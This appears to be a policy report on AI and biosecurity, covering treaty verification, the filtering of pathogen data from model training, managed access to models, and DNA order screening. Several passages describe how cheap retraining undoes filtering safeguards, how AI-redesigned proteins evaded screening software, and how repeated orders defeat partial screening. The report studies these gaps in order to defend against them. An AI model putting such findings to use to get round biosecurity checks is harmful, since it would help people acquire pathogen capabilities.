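Russia called the proposal "brilliant", although it had spent years accusing the United States of running biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Specialists disagreed about how useful AI would be, but Fluegel found none who thought it could verify the treaty by itself. Fluegel advised them to worry less about the technology and take advantage of the president's sudden interest in the treaty, whose verification the United States had resisted for more than two decades. That was sensible advice in December 2025, but it depended on the administration staying interested.

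*Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, calls the use of AI to detect weapons programmes "largely untested" and describes more routine uses as more promising. AI could help national regulators who oversee laboratories reconcile inventories, door records and equipment logs, which different systems store in different formats. Drug manufacturers already use AI to find anomalies in similar records. It could also check a government's declaration for inconsistencies before it is submitted, though nobody has yet used AI for the convention's reports.

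These uses have an advantage over international verification because a regulator can see a laboratory's internal records and send someone to ask about them. Software working for other governments would mostly have to rely on what is visible from outside.

### What software could learn about one laboratory

A hypothetical state institute makes livestock vaccines. It has a high-containment laboratory, a production hall and a contract with the army, and its government declares it every year. Another government's software collects everything it can find about the institute and reports four oddities.

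| Source | What the software could notice | What it could not tell |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly declarations | The containment area has doubled, but the described research is the same | Whether an official copied last year's text |
| Scientific papers | Six specialists stopped publishing in the same year | Whether they retired, joined a company or began secret work |
| Trade records | The institute imported far more growth medium than its vaccine output needs | Whether it was preparing for a large order |
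| Satellite images | A new building has its own power supply and a second fence | What happens inside |

A human analyst would need weeks to find all of this for one institute. Software could do it for thousands of institutes, in dozens of languages, and repeat the search every month. It would also detect gradual changes that a person reading one declaration at a time would miss. This would be an improvement, because most declarations now get little scrutiny.

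But the software cannot determine which organism is in the tanks or why it is there. *Trump-Xi Summit*, a September 2026 article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation in Washington, says that the use of a biological tool reveals almost nothing about the user's intent. If one in 2,000 such institutes hides a weapons programme, and an unexplained surplus of growth medium is 20 times as common at those institutes as at innocent ones, a surplus raises the probability of a weapons programme from 0.05 percent to about 1 percent. If the missing authors are an equally strong and independent clue, the probability rises to about 17 percent.

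The second step is probably wrong, because the clues may share an innocent cause. If the army had ordered a large, confidential stock of vaccine, the institute would buy more growth medium, move scientists to unpublished work and build a second fence. Software that treated each oddity as separate evidence would overestimate the chance of a weapons program. A government that knew which records the software used could also make them look normal, so finding nothing suspicious would not prove much.

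Trade data did help to expose Iraq's biological weapons programme. In the 1990s, UN inspectors learned that Iraq had imported tonnes of growth medium, far more than its hospitals could have used. Iraqi officials could not account for it when confronted, and in 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons. The inspectors could press Iraq for an explanation because the Security Council had given them sweeping powers after Iraq lost the 1991 war, but no one has such powers over the livestock institute.

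The institute would therefore find it very hard to clear its name. It could let its accusers in, but they would see its security arrangements and commercial methods, and they could still claim that it had removed the evidence beforehand. Meanwhile, suppliers might cancel orders and foreign scientists might leave, which would damage the country's ability to control animal disease. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged attack, but not a suspected weapons programme where nobody has used a weapon.

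A false accusation can also contribute to a war. In February 2003, the United States told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The claim rested largely on one defector, who had invented it. The United States invaded the following month. Even without a war, the accused country's neighbours might believe the accusation and start their own weapons research, and governments might dismiss the next warning even if it was true.

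AI verification would therefore still need inspectors. The software could help them choose where to go, but without them nobody could settle the suspicions it raised. Trump's condition that everyone should trust the system raises further problems. Other governments would want to know who trained the software, whose satellite images it used and whether it examined American laboratories as closely as theirs. An accused government would also want to see the evidence, which an intelligence agency might refuse to reveal.

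### The Working Group's last year

The only negotiations that could produce inspectors began before Trump's speech. In 2022, the convention's parties set up a Working Group to strengthen the treaty, with 60 days of meetings over four years. It decides by consensus, so any party can block its report. The group failed to finish in December 2025, when its members had formally agreed on only about half the text, according to CBW Events. They scheduled three more weeks of meetings for 2026, in February, August and December.

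An early version of the text, the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), proposes another working group, open to all parties, to develop a verification system, which the text itself would not create. The new group would consider compulsory declarations, on-site and off-site checks, investigations and possibly a new organisation. Governments could volunteer for trial inspections with industry. The group would report to the 2032 review conference, or earlier if the parties called a special conference. Even if the negotiation succeeds, inspections might therefore not begin until well into the 2030s.

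By February 2026 the parties agreed that the 2027 review conference should create this second group, as CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) reported, but they disagreed about its task. The United States wanted verification to focus on the articles that ban biological weapons and require countries to destroy them. Many others wanted it to cover more of the treaty, and some wanted to include the duty to share biology for peaceful purposes. The United States has long been cautious about binding rules, and in August its diplomats also questioned the references to legally binding measures, despite Trump's promise to enforce the convention.

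The early draft's sections on science and verification refer to "emerging and converging technologies" but do not mention AI. But in August the Brazilian chair, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, opened the session by citing reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses never seen in nature. He warned of a gap between such capabilities and governments' ability to understand and control them.

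A proposed science advisory body could help close that gap. Under the draft, each party could have one expert in a review group, and a smaller committee of up to 25 would write findings and recommendations. Temporary groups of up to 15 could study narrow subjects, and AI would be an obvious choice. The OPCW's working group on AI shows how useful such a group can be, and the biological convention has no equivalent. But the advisers would adopt reports by consensus, with room for minority views, and would have no power over policy.

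In August, delegates argued about how often the body should report. Russia and Iran wanted its advice to go to the review conferences, which meet every five years. Britain objected that storing up five annual reports would seriously undermine their value, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*. Britain was right about AI, since a report on the models of 2027 would be out of date by 2032. The next day, the parties compromised on annual reports to all governments, with a five-year compilation for the review conference.

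Other disputes continued. The United States rejected language on gender balance and fair geographical representation among the experts. Uganda's delegate replied that a country with so many disease outbreaks should be represented when experts discuss them. Russia would not agree to some paragraphs until others accepted its position on consensus, which would allow one country to block decisions in the new bodies as well.

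The August session ended with 93.5 percent of the text agreed formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But the remaining text contains the hardest disputes, and any party may withdraw its agreement to a paragraph until all of them accept the whole report. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding".

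The final session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, followed by the annual meeting of the parties from 14 to 16 December. If the session fails, many governments may be unwilling to pay for another four years of talks. Some delegates have privately mentioned working through the 1925 Geneva Protocol instead. That treaty bans the use of biological weapons, so it could support investigations of attacks, but it would be a poor basis for inspecting laboratories when nobody has used a weapon.

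Outside the talks, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that any new measures should cover threats to agriculture and equipment as well as risks from AI. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) argues that calls for an international agreement against using AI to make biological weapons are disconnected from reality. The convention already prohibits that use, so a new ban would add little. Lewis's pessimism is easier to justify when applied to verifying compliance, which the parties have debated for three decades.

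### Control and the right to peaceful biology

The most difficult dispute is about trade. Article III of the convention forbids parties from helping anyone acquire biological weapons, while Article X gives them a right to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. A fermenter could fall under either article. *BWC Article X* (2025), a preprint on the clause, points out that the treaty has no body to decide such cases, so each government interprets its own duty to share.

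Countries that export biotechnology want to keep the final say over licences. Their best argument is that they would be partly responsible if their equipment ended up in a weapons programme, and they could not take it back. They may also refuse a licence because of secret intelligence that they cannot show the buyer. If an international forum could overrule them, a government with a hidden programme could use the forum to obtain what it needed.

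Importing countries reply that they gave up biological weapons partly in return for access to peaceful biology. A supplier may refuse to sell to a vaccine manufacturer without giving evidence, and the buyer has nowhere to appeal. Disease outbreaks are often worst in countries that can't make their own equipment, so a mistaken refusal can lead to deaths there. Importers also suspect that suppliers sometimes use security as an excuse to protect their companies or punish a political opponent, which is hard to disprove because the decisions are secret.

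In August, India and Norway proposed, as a compromise, a forum where governments would discuss "opportunities and obstacles" in cooperation and share experience, without ruling on individual licences. Australia wanted "challenges" instead of "obstacles", and Cuba suggested using both words. Iran asked for a reference to export control regimes, while the United States proposed a paragraph on the importance of national controls for preventing proliferation, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026). By the end of the week the parties had agreed on part of the text, mostly by recalling statements from earlier conferences.

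A reasonable compromise would let exporters keep the decision but expect them to answer within a fixed time, give reasons where they can, and help a refused buyer find a safer alternative. This would help a country that only needs vaccine equipment, though it would not satisfy one that wants all sanctions ended.

Limits on biological AI models would cause the same dispute, though offers of protective tools could ease it. Fluegel suggests that the United States could supply poorer countries with AI for medical research and for preparing their declarations. Smith and colleagues also want the parties to treat digital capacity as part of cooperation under Article X. But a government that prepares its declaration with American software may worry that the supplier can read the drafts. More governments would accept tools that they can run on their own computers.

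### Secret biodefence

Biodefence can look like weapons work for the same reason as chemical defence. A military laboratory might use AI to predict how a virus could change to escape a vaccine, and that prediction would help a weapons designer as much as the vaccine's designers. If the laboratory is secret, a foreign agency may know only that the military is studying dangerous pathogens with powerful models.

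The United States caused such suspicion in 2001. That September, *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small plant to test whether terrorists could make germs with commercial equipment, and had copied a Soviet bomblet for spreading them. Officials called the work defensive, but the government had left it out of its yearly declarations. Less than two months earlier, the government had also rejected the verification protocol, partly to protect its biodefence work. If another country had done the same, the United States would almost certainly have suspected a weapons programme.

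AI could make such misunderstandings more common because much of the work needs no special building. According to enikos.gr's summary of a September 2026 *New York Times* analysis, requests about pathogens had reached Anthropic from abroad, apparently from state laboratories. Such requests could come from a weapons programme, a biodefence programme or a public health institute. NTI worries that rivalry over AI will lead China and the United States to assume the worst about each other's biological work, in which case each might expand its own programme.

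Governments could reduce this risk without publishing dangerous results. The yearly biodefence form already covers a programme's aims, funding, facilities and main research, so a government could also state which laboratories use AI, for what purpose, and who approves the riskiest projects. It should withhold the predictions themselves, since a list of changes that defeat a vaccine would help an attacker. The 2025 draft proposes starting a review of the declaration forms in 2027, which would be a good time to add a question about AI.

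Foreign scientists could also visit. Some governments have already invited others to tour their biodefence laboratories, and the draft would create a platform for sharing lessons from such voluntary measures. Visitors to an AI project would need to talk to the staff and see how managers approve the work, because a room of computers looks the same whatever they are calculating.

Smith and colleagues describe a technique for protecting laboratory records that could also help here. The laboratory would keep a full log of its AI work and regularly publish a short digital fingerprint of the log, which reveals nothing about its contents. If another country later accused the laboratory of weapons work, agreed experts could read the log in private and recalculate the fingerprint. A match would show that nobody had altered the log since the fingerprint was published, but the laboratory could still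 have done other work on an unlogged computer.

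## Keeping dangerous biological data out of AI training

A laboratory that wants to predict how a virus could change to escape a vaccine would probably use a biological design tool rather than a chatbot. Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological molecules. Scientists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid in its chain. A typical protein model is trained by predicting letters that its developers have hidden, and it learns which strings resemble natural proteins. It can then score a mutation by how natural the changed protein looks, since a very unnatural change will often stop the protein from working. Genome models learn from DNA in a similar way, and some can write new sequences.

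The results of biological design tools mostly make sense only to specialists. A podcast from Lawfare, a website on law and security, separates two dangers of AI in biology: it may help novices, or it may extend what experts can do. Design tools mainly pose the second danger. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) notes that scientists are combining biological models with general-purpose AI agents. An agent could run a design tool for someone who doesn't understand it, so these tools may come to help novices too.

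Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index*, treats design tools as a different kind of threat from chatbots. They also need different safeguards. A company can train a chatbot to refuse a question about weapons, but a string of letters typed into a design tool comes with no stated purpose. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, argue that filters on inputs or outputs are poorly suited to biology because nobody can reliably predict what an unfamiliar sequence will do. Some developers have therefore tried to prevent models from gaining dangerous abilities by leaving some data out of training.

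### Who builds the tools

Most developers of biological AI models are in universities. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, published in February 2026, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, including a few frontier language models.

| Feature | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Public code for running the model | 58% |
| Public training data | 46% |
| Downloadable weights (the trained parameters) | 23% |
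| Access only through a hosted programming interface | 3.8% |
| Any documented safeguard | 3.2% |
| Documented risk assessment before release | 2.5% |

More than half of the models with safeguards are frontier language models. Without them, the share of models that have safeguards falls to 1.4 percent. Epoch AI's percentages imply that about 17 biological models have safeguards, and that about six of those were trained on filtered data. These figures overstate the problem, since many of the tools do harmless things such as matching a drug to its target. Epoch AI also knows little about the models that drug companies build for themselves.

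Laws on advanced AI mostly miss these developers because their thresholds are based on computing power. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier models starts at 10²⁶. The largest biological models in Epoch AI's database used about 10²⁴. A university group can therefore release a model that predicts how a virus spreads without reaching either threshold. Many American rules on risky biological research have the opposite gap, because they bind only scientists who take government grants and so miss privately funded work.

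Each developer must judge the risk alone. *Protein Set Transformer* rates the risk of its virus model as low, partly because only 0.2 percent of the viruses in the training data infect humans. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale*, from July 2026, presents models whose training data include human pathogens, and argues for releasing them because they analyse sequences and do not write new ones. That difference matters, but a model that only analyses sequences could still help someone choose among designs from another source.

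### The viruses missing from Evo 2

Evo 2 is the best-known attempt to leave dangerous data out. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, built this genome model with the chip company NVIDIA and several universities. They trained it on 9.3 trillion DNA letters from more than 128,000 genomes, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025). They published the weights, the code and the training data. To reduce the risk of releasing these, they left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, but kept viruses that infect bacteria.

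As released, Evo 2 produced only random DNA when prompted for the viruses excluded from its training data, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year*. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested a version of the model on 16 sets of laboratory data on mutations in human viruses. They compared the model's ranking of the mutations with the measured one, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. The model averaged 0.034, so its rankings had almost no relation to the laboratory results. Evo 2 still did well on other tasks. In the Arc Institute's own tests, it was more than 90 percent accurate at telling harmless from possibly harmful mutations in a gene linked to breast cancer.

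People who have the model's files can largely undo the exclusion by training the model further. Wei and colleagues found that training on suitable data restored much of the missing ability at modest cost, raising the average score to 0.164.

Even that score is low. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that large biological models still struggle to predict the effects of viral mutations and to handle cases unlike their training data. The exclusion is easy to undo, but the ability it withholds is still weak. Undoing it would matter more if the models improved.

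Nobody trained a second Evo 2 with the viruses included, so the exact effect of leaving them out is unknown. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made that kind of comparison for protein models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They used the design of ESM-2, which 58 other models in Epoch AI's database build on, and trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one model on all the proteins and others on a filtered set.

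Filtering had a greater effect on larger models. The largest unfiltered model was much better than the smallest at predicting mutations in both viral and non-viral proteins. Without viral proteins in the training data, the same increase in size produced 99 percent of that improvement on non-viral proteins but only 36 percent on viral ones.

A narrow filter also worked surprisingly well. At the second-largest size, removing all viral proteins and their close relatives discarded 4.8 percent of the database. Removing only proteins from human-infecting viruses discarded 0.11 percent and had nearly two-thirds of the broader filter's effect on how well the model handled viral proteins.

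The loss varied widely between virus families, however. Most of it was on retroviruses (the family that includes HIV), which the unfiltered models had learned best. For some other families, the filter made almost no difference. Maiwald and colleagues also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and they tested knowledge of viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the missing data, which restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing time, even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much bigger models. For now, the filter mainly stops people who use a model without modifying it. They conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models, or to the data that would restore the ability. They found some evidence that controlling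 the data would work, since a model's skill with one family of viruses depended largely on having been trained on data from that family.

### Filtering what language models read

Chatbots learn about biology from text, including papers and textbooks, which developers can also filter. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text filtered to remove documents on biology that might be relevant to weapons.

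The strictest filter was a crude one that discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list. This removed about one in twelve documents, which must have included a lot of harmless biology. In a less strict version, a second program checked some of the flagged documents and put back the ones that looked safe. The whole process used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training.

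O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also added a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. On that harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense or reading.

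The filtered models were also much harder to tamper with than models given safeguards after training. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining, more than ten times as many as the other models. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing for such an attack costs less than $100 if the attacker already has suitable data and the skill to use it. Filtering text therefore adds some work for a skilled attacker and a good deal more for an unskilled one.

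Filtering cannot stop a model from using information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well, as they presumably would with a search engine. A second safeguard, added after training, helped with this, but no combination they tried withstood every attack. They point out that a person with a search engine could find the same passage without the model. This is reassuring about isolated facts, but less so about a model that can read fifty papers and explain how they fit together.

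The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, but this did not work and sometimes raised the filtered models' scores on the test. A 6.9-billion-parameter model is also small, and a frontier model might be able to work out some of what its developers had removed.

Work in 2026 has partly answered the question of model size. Rathi and Radford filtered the training text of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering had a greater effect on larger models. Roland and colleagues found the same trend up to 5 billion parameters with a different method, which confines dangerous knowledge to a part of the model that developers can remove. One training run then yields two models, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. That would get around the problem that the same file can often be used for both protection and harm.

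Some large companies already filter dangerous biological material out of their training data. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio reports in its *2025 in Review* that it gave frontier developers lists of dangerous topics to remove, which they used in designing several models. But O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what developers had published and found no precise details of what they filtered, how much, or how they checked the result, so outsiders have to take the companies' claims on trust.

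### Grading the data by risk

If training a model on the data a filter removed can undo the filter, governments could try to control that data. More than 100 researchers endorsed this idea around a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where biologists had agreed on rules for genetic engineering. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) builds on the idea by proposing five Biosecurity Data Levels.

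| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is most of biology | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect complex organisms | Managed access, with a log of use |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Proof of identity |
| 3 | Traits of human viruses, such as how easily they spread | Approval of each use, in a secure computing environment |
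| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous | Screening beforehand, in a secure computing environment |

At the top two levels, scientists would send their code to a secure computer instead of downloading the data, and only checked results would come out. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way through the OpenSAFELY system. Training a large AI model this way would be harder, because it needs far more computing power and because the trained model may be too dangerous to release.

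The scheme would cover only newly created data. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to set up an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as grant recipients. Scientists would classify their data before collecting them, get a decision within a guaranteed time and have a right of appeal. The deadline and right of appeal respond to complaints about the committees that control access to human genetic data in the United States, which can take months to decide and whose refusals are hard to challenge.

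No government or major archive is known to have adopted the levels. The nearest existing practice is at GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences, where users must register with an institutional email address and accept its terms. Registration alone does little to keep data out of AI training, however, as Epoch AI counts 38 models trained on GISAID's data.

American policy is mostly moving towards making more data available for AI. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource* emphasises how much AI in biology depends on such data. In an April memo, EBRC (2026), a consortium of engineering biologists, proposes connecting the country's scattered databases under common terms, with wide access in general and controls on sensitive data. That may be the most practical way to introduce the levels, because labelling data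 while building a new system is much easier than adding labels to dozens of old ones.

### Managed access to the tools

A developer can also keep the model on its own computers and let people use it over the internet. Users send a sequence and get a result but never have the weights, so nobody outside can retrain the model or remove its safeguards. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for NTI, proposes sorting tools into four levels of risk. Anyone could download tools at the lowest level. For the others, users would have to show that they were legitimate, with easier checks for those who only use the tool online.

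Commercial developers already manage access to some biological models. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins, but gives the weights only to people with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation. Its website also blocks predictions for certain viral proteins. EvolutionaryScale offers its protein model ESM3 online and released a smaller version, trained on data with viral proteins removed, for academic research. NTI reports that more companies are selling biological design as an online service, so commercial interest may spread managed access faster than biosecurity policy does.

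Universities have less reason than companies to manage access to their models. A company earns money from an online service, but a professor who has published a model gains nothing from running a server for years and checking users' credentials. Carter and Butchello therefore want funders to offer cheap computing to developers who manage access properly. This is a sensible use of a modest sum, and a funder could make managed access a condition of the grant without waiting for a new law.

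Someone still has to decide which users are legitimate. Feldman and colleagues propose three tiers of identity checks modelled on banks' rules against money laundering. CEPI, an international body that funds vaccines against epidemics, plans managed access for its Pandemic Preparedness Engine, an AI system for designing vaccines. In March 2026 it discussed with African health officials how scientists everywhere could get what they need. A check that relies on having an email address from a famous university would shut out many of the people closest to the next outbreak. It would also strengthen the complaint, familiar from the Biological Weapons Convention, that rich countries keep the useful parts of biology for themselves.

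OpenAI has gone furthest with a general model. Its Rosalind Biodefense programme gives selected government and biodefence users its most capable life-science tools. Benjamin Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings welcome such early access in *The time window before biological AI spreads* (2026), provided that defenders use the time to improve tests, vaccines and screening, and that outsiders can see what changed. They note that the US government's own step in this direction, an executive order of June 2026, is voluntary and covers cybersecurity. The order gives the government up to 30 days with a model before release, but checking a biological risk may take months.

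### Vaccines, surveillance and data already public

Vaccine designers need much of the data that worries biosecurity experts. To make a vaccine that keeps working, they must know which mutations let a virus escape the immune system, and the proposed scheme would classify that data as level 3 or 4. A University of Virginia scientist considers how the levels would have worked in early 2020 in the blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026).

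Bloomfield and colleagues propose a partial solution, lifting the restrictions for any pathogen that causes a significant outbreak. Such an exemption would be difficult to time. Chinese scientists published the coronavirus genome around 11 January 2020, and vaccine designers started work within days, but the World Health Organization did not declare an emergency until 30 January. An exemption that waited for the declaration would have come nearly three weeks after the genome was published. It also would not have covered earlier research. Several COVID-19 vaccines relied on a way of stabilising a viral protein that scientists had worked out years before on a related virus, when there was no pandemic to justify an exemption.

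Disease surveillance would suffer most from controls at level 1. Public health laboratories share large numbers of ordinary virus sequences so that others can spot new variants, and even a short delay makes the data less useful. The security benefit would be small, because archives worldwide already hold huge numbers of similar sequences that nobody can recall. *Bioinfohazards*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Jassi Pannu, one of the scheme's designers, gives an estimate that only 1 percent of biological data would face restrictions. That figure seems to describe the data that link sequences to dangerous traits, and it is a good argument for restricting those data first and leaving ordinary sequences alone.

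The case for holding back new data at the top levels is much stronger. To learn what thousands of mutations do to a virus, scientists have to make the variants and test them in a laboratory, which takes money, skill and time. Someone who can download a model and rent a computer for $80 usually can't do that. If the results are never made public, a small group would have to run the experiments itself, and a group with that ability would already be dangerous without AI. A state weapons programme could produce its own data in secret, so the controls would hardly slow it.

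How long data controls would work depends on whether models continue to need such data. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model learns abilities close to what its training data describe, but they admit that some models can already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will grow. If larger models learned to infer dangerous traits from the public archives, keeping new experiments secret would protect much less. The evidence so far favors controls, since models still do badly on viruses unlike those they trained on. But a laboratory in any country could publish the same kind of measurements at any time, and one unrestricted copy would end the delay that controls provide.

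## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Nobody can recall a dangerous dataset or model once it is on the internet, but someone must turn a design into physical material, usually DNA, before it can infect anyone. Most biologists order long pieces of DNA by sending the sequence to a company, which builds the molecule and ships it. Christine Wormuth of NTI calls this the point where "digital ideas become physical reality". A check at this point works the same way whether a chatbot, a biological design tool or a person wrote the sequence.

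The fullest case for screening DNA orders is *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay that staff of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, wrote for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They and their research partners assessed more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. Nearly every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen uses synthetic DNA. A DNA order also reveals much more about its purpose than an order for petri dishes does. Only about 200 companies make gene-length DNA, and about 70 percent of them are in the United States, China and the EU. Sentinel Bio funds screening projects, so it has a stake in this conclusion, but the reasons are sound.

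### How a supplier checks an order

A supplier's software compares each order with a database of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Most orders match nothing. When an order does match, an employee finds out what the sequence does and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. The supplier also checks the customer's employer and publications, and whether the customer is on a sanctions list. A vaccine institute that has studied a virus for years would probably get its order, while a new company with no known laboratory would have to answer questions first. The supplier can then ship the order, refuse it or report it to the police.

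Many large suppliers have screened orders voluntarily for well over a decade through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. But they have compiled their lists of dangerous sequences independently, so one company may accept an order that another would flag, as *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* pointed out in 2024. Other companies hardly screen at all. Staff at Sentinel Bio had a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome delivered to a shared office, and nobody asked them any questions. A 2025 study suggested that many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks. Critics disputed its methods, but according to IFP, several unpublished tests support the general finding. The testers kept those results secret to avoid exposing particular weaknesses. That is reasonable, but it means outsiders have to trust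 their summary.

### Proteins redesigned by AI

In late 2023, Microsoft researchers began to study whether AI protein-design tools could defeat screening software. They also wanted to know whether they could work "quickly and quietly" with the people responsible for the software to fix it, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*. They found that the software did not adequately detect dangerous proteins that AI had rewritten.

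The researchers told the software's makers before they told the public. They worked confidentially with partners for ten months on tests and fixes, and Microsoft reports that users around the world have adopted the fixes. Particle News' *Microsoft led study exposes AI biosecurity gap as patches lift detection* reports that three of the four software providers installed updates, and average detection rose to about 97 percent of the redesigned proteins that the researchers thought most likely to still work.

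The study was done entirely on computers, so nobody knows whether those proteins would have worked. Researchers later made a few harmless proteins that AI had redesigned in a similar way, and these did not reliably keep their function. The danger in 2025 was therefore probably smaller than the gap in the software implied. But the 97 percent figure comes from tests against tools from about 2023, so it is weak evidence about newer ones. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) warn in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, an update from Sentinel Bio, that AI agents have become so capable that many screening procedures may now be inadequate without further repairs.

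The researchers also had to decide how much to publish. *Science* rejected their first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. The rejection did not surprise Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, because the team wanted to prevent the wrong people from reproducing it. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the solution, a system of tiered access to the sensitive data and methods. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit organisation, judges each request and decides how much to share. *Science* had never used such a system. This form of managed access lets qualified critics check the result without giving everyone the details.

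### The law in December 2026

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the development of American screening policy as a series of reactive steps. The health department published voluntary guidance in 2010. In April 2024, the Biden administration issued a framework that required scientists with federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. Suppliers only had to declare that they screened. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, with stronger enforcement.

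The White House published the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. It takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it works. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers with simulated attacks. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years, even if only one of its researchers was responsible.

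These penalties improve on self-declaration, but they depend on federal money. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, about a quarter of American research on human pathogens receives no federal funding. A future president could also revise the policy, and NIST may lack the money to carry out its part. Drew Endy of Stanford University raised that concern in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*.

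Congress could extend screening to everyone. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* in January 2026, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It would direct the commerce secretary to write binding rules for suppliers. The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197. NTI wants Congress to merge the two and pass the result early in the next session, which begins in January 2027. If the bills haven't passed by then, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

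Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, survey the rules elsewhere.

| Place | Measure | Status | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National screening policy | Issued November 2026, in full force October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them |
| United States | S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Before Congress | Nobody yet |
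| Britain | Screening guidance | Published October 2024 | Nobody, as it is voluntary |
| European Union | Biotech Act | Proposed December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 | Nobody yet; later, all businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Stalled in a dispute over genetically modified organisms | Nobody yet |
| China | No national screening guidance | None | Nobody, though some large suppliers screen voluntarily |
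| International | ISO 20688-2 | Published 2024 | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it |

The American funding policy is therefore the only binding measure in the table. The European proposal would go furthest, with audits of suppliers and fines of up to 5 percent of a company's annual worldwide revenue. China matters most among the countries without rules because it has about a third of the world's suppliers. Two large Chinese suppliers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, have joined the industry consortium and say they follow its standards.

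American rules can affect companies abroad. The United States buys 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA, so foreign suppliers have a reason to qualify for its market. Sentinel Bio staff spoke to a German supplier that adopted better screening software because its customers wanted to remain eligible for American grants. That is only one case, and the incentive doesn't affect a supplier whose customers don't need such grants.

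### When only part of the market screens

Suppose the world has 100 DNA suppliers of equal size, and 80 of them screen orders and catch 90 percent of the dangerous ones. A careless buyer who picks a supplier at random will fail 72 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.9). But if a refusal has no consequences, a determined buyer who tries five times has an 81 percent chance of getting at least one order through (1 − 0.72⁵).

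A refusal might end the attempt, because the supplier alerts the police or the buyer becomes too frightened to continue. If each refusal has an even chance of doing so, the determined buyer's chance of success falls to 43 percent.

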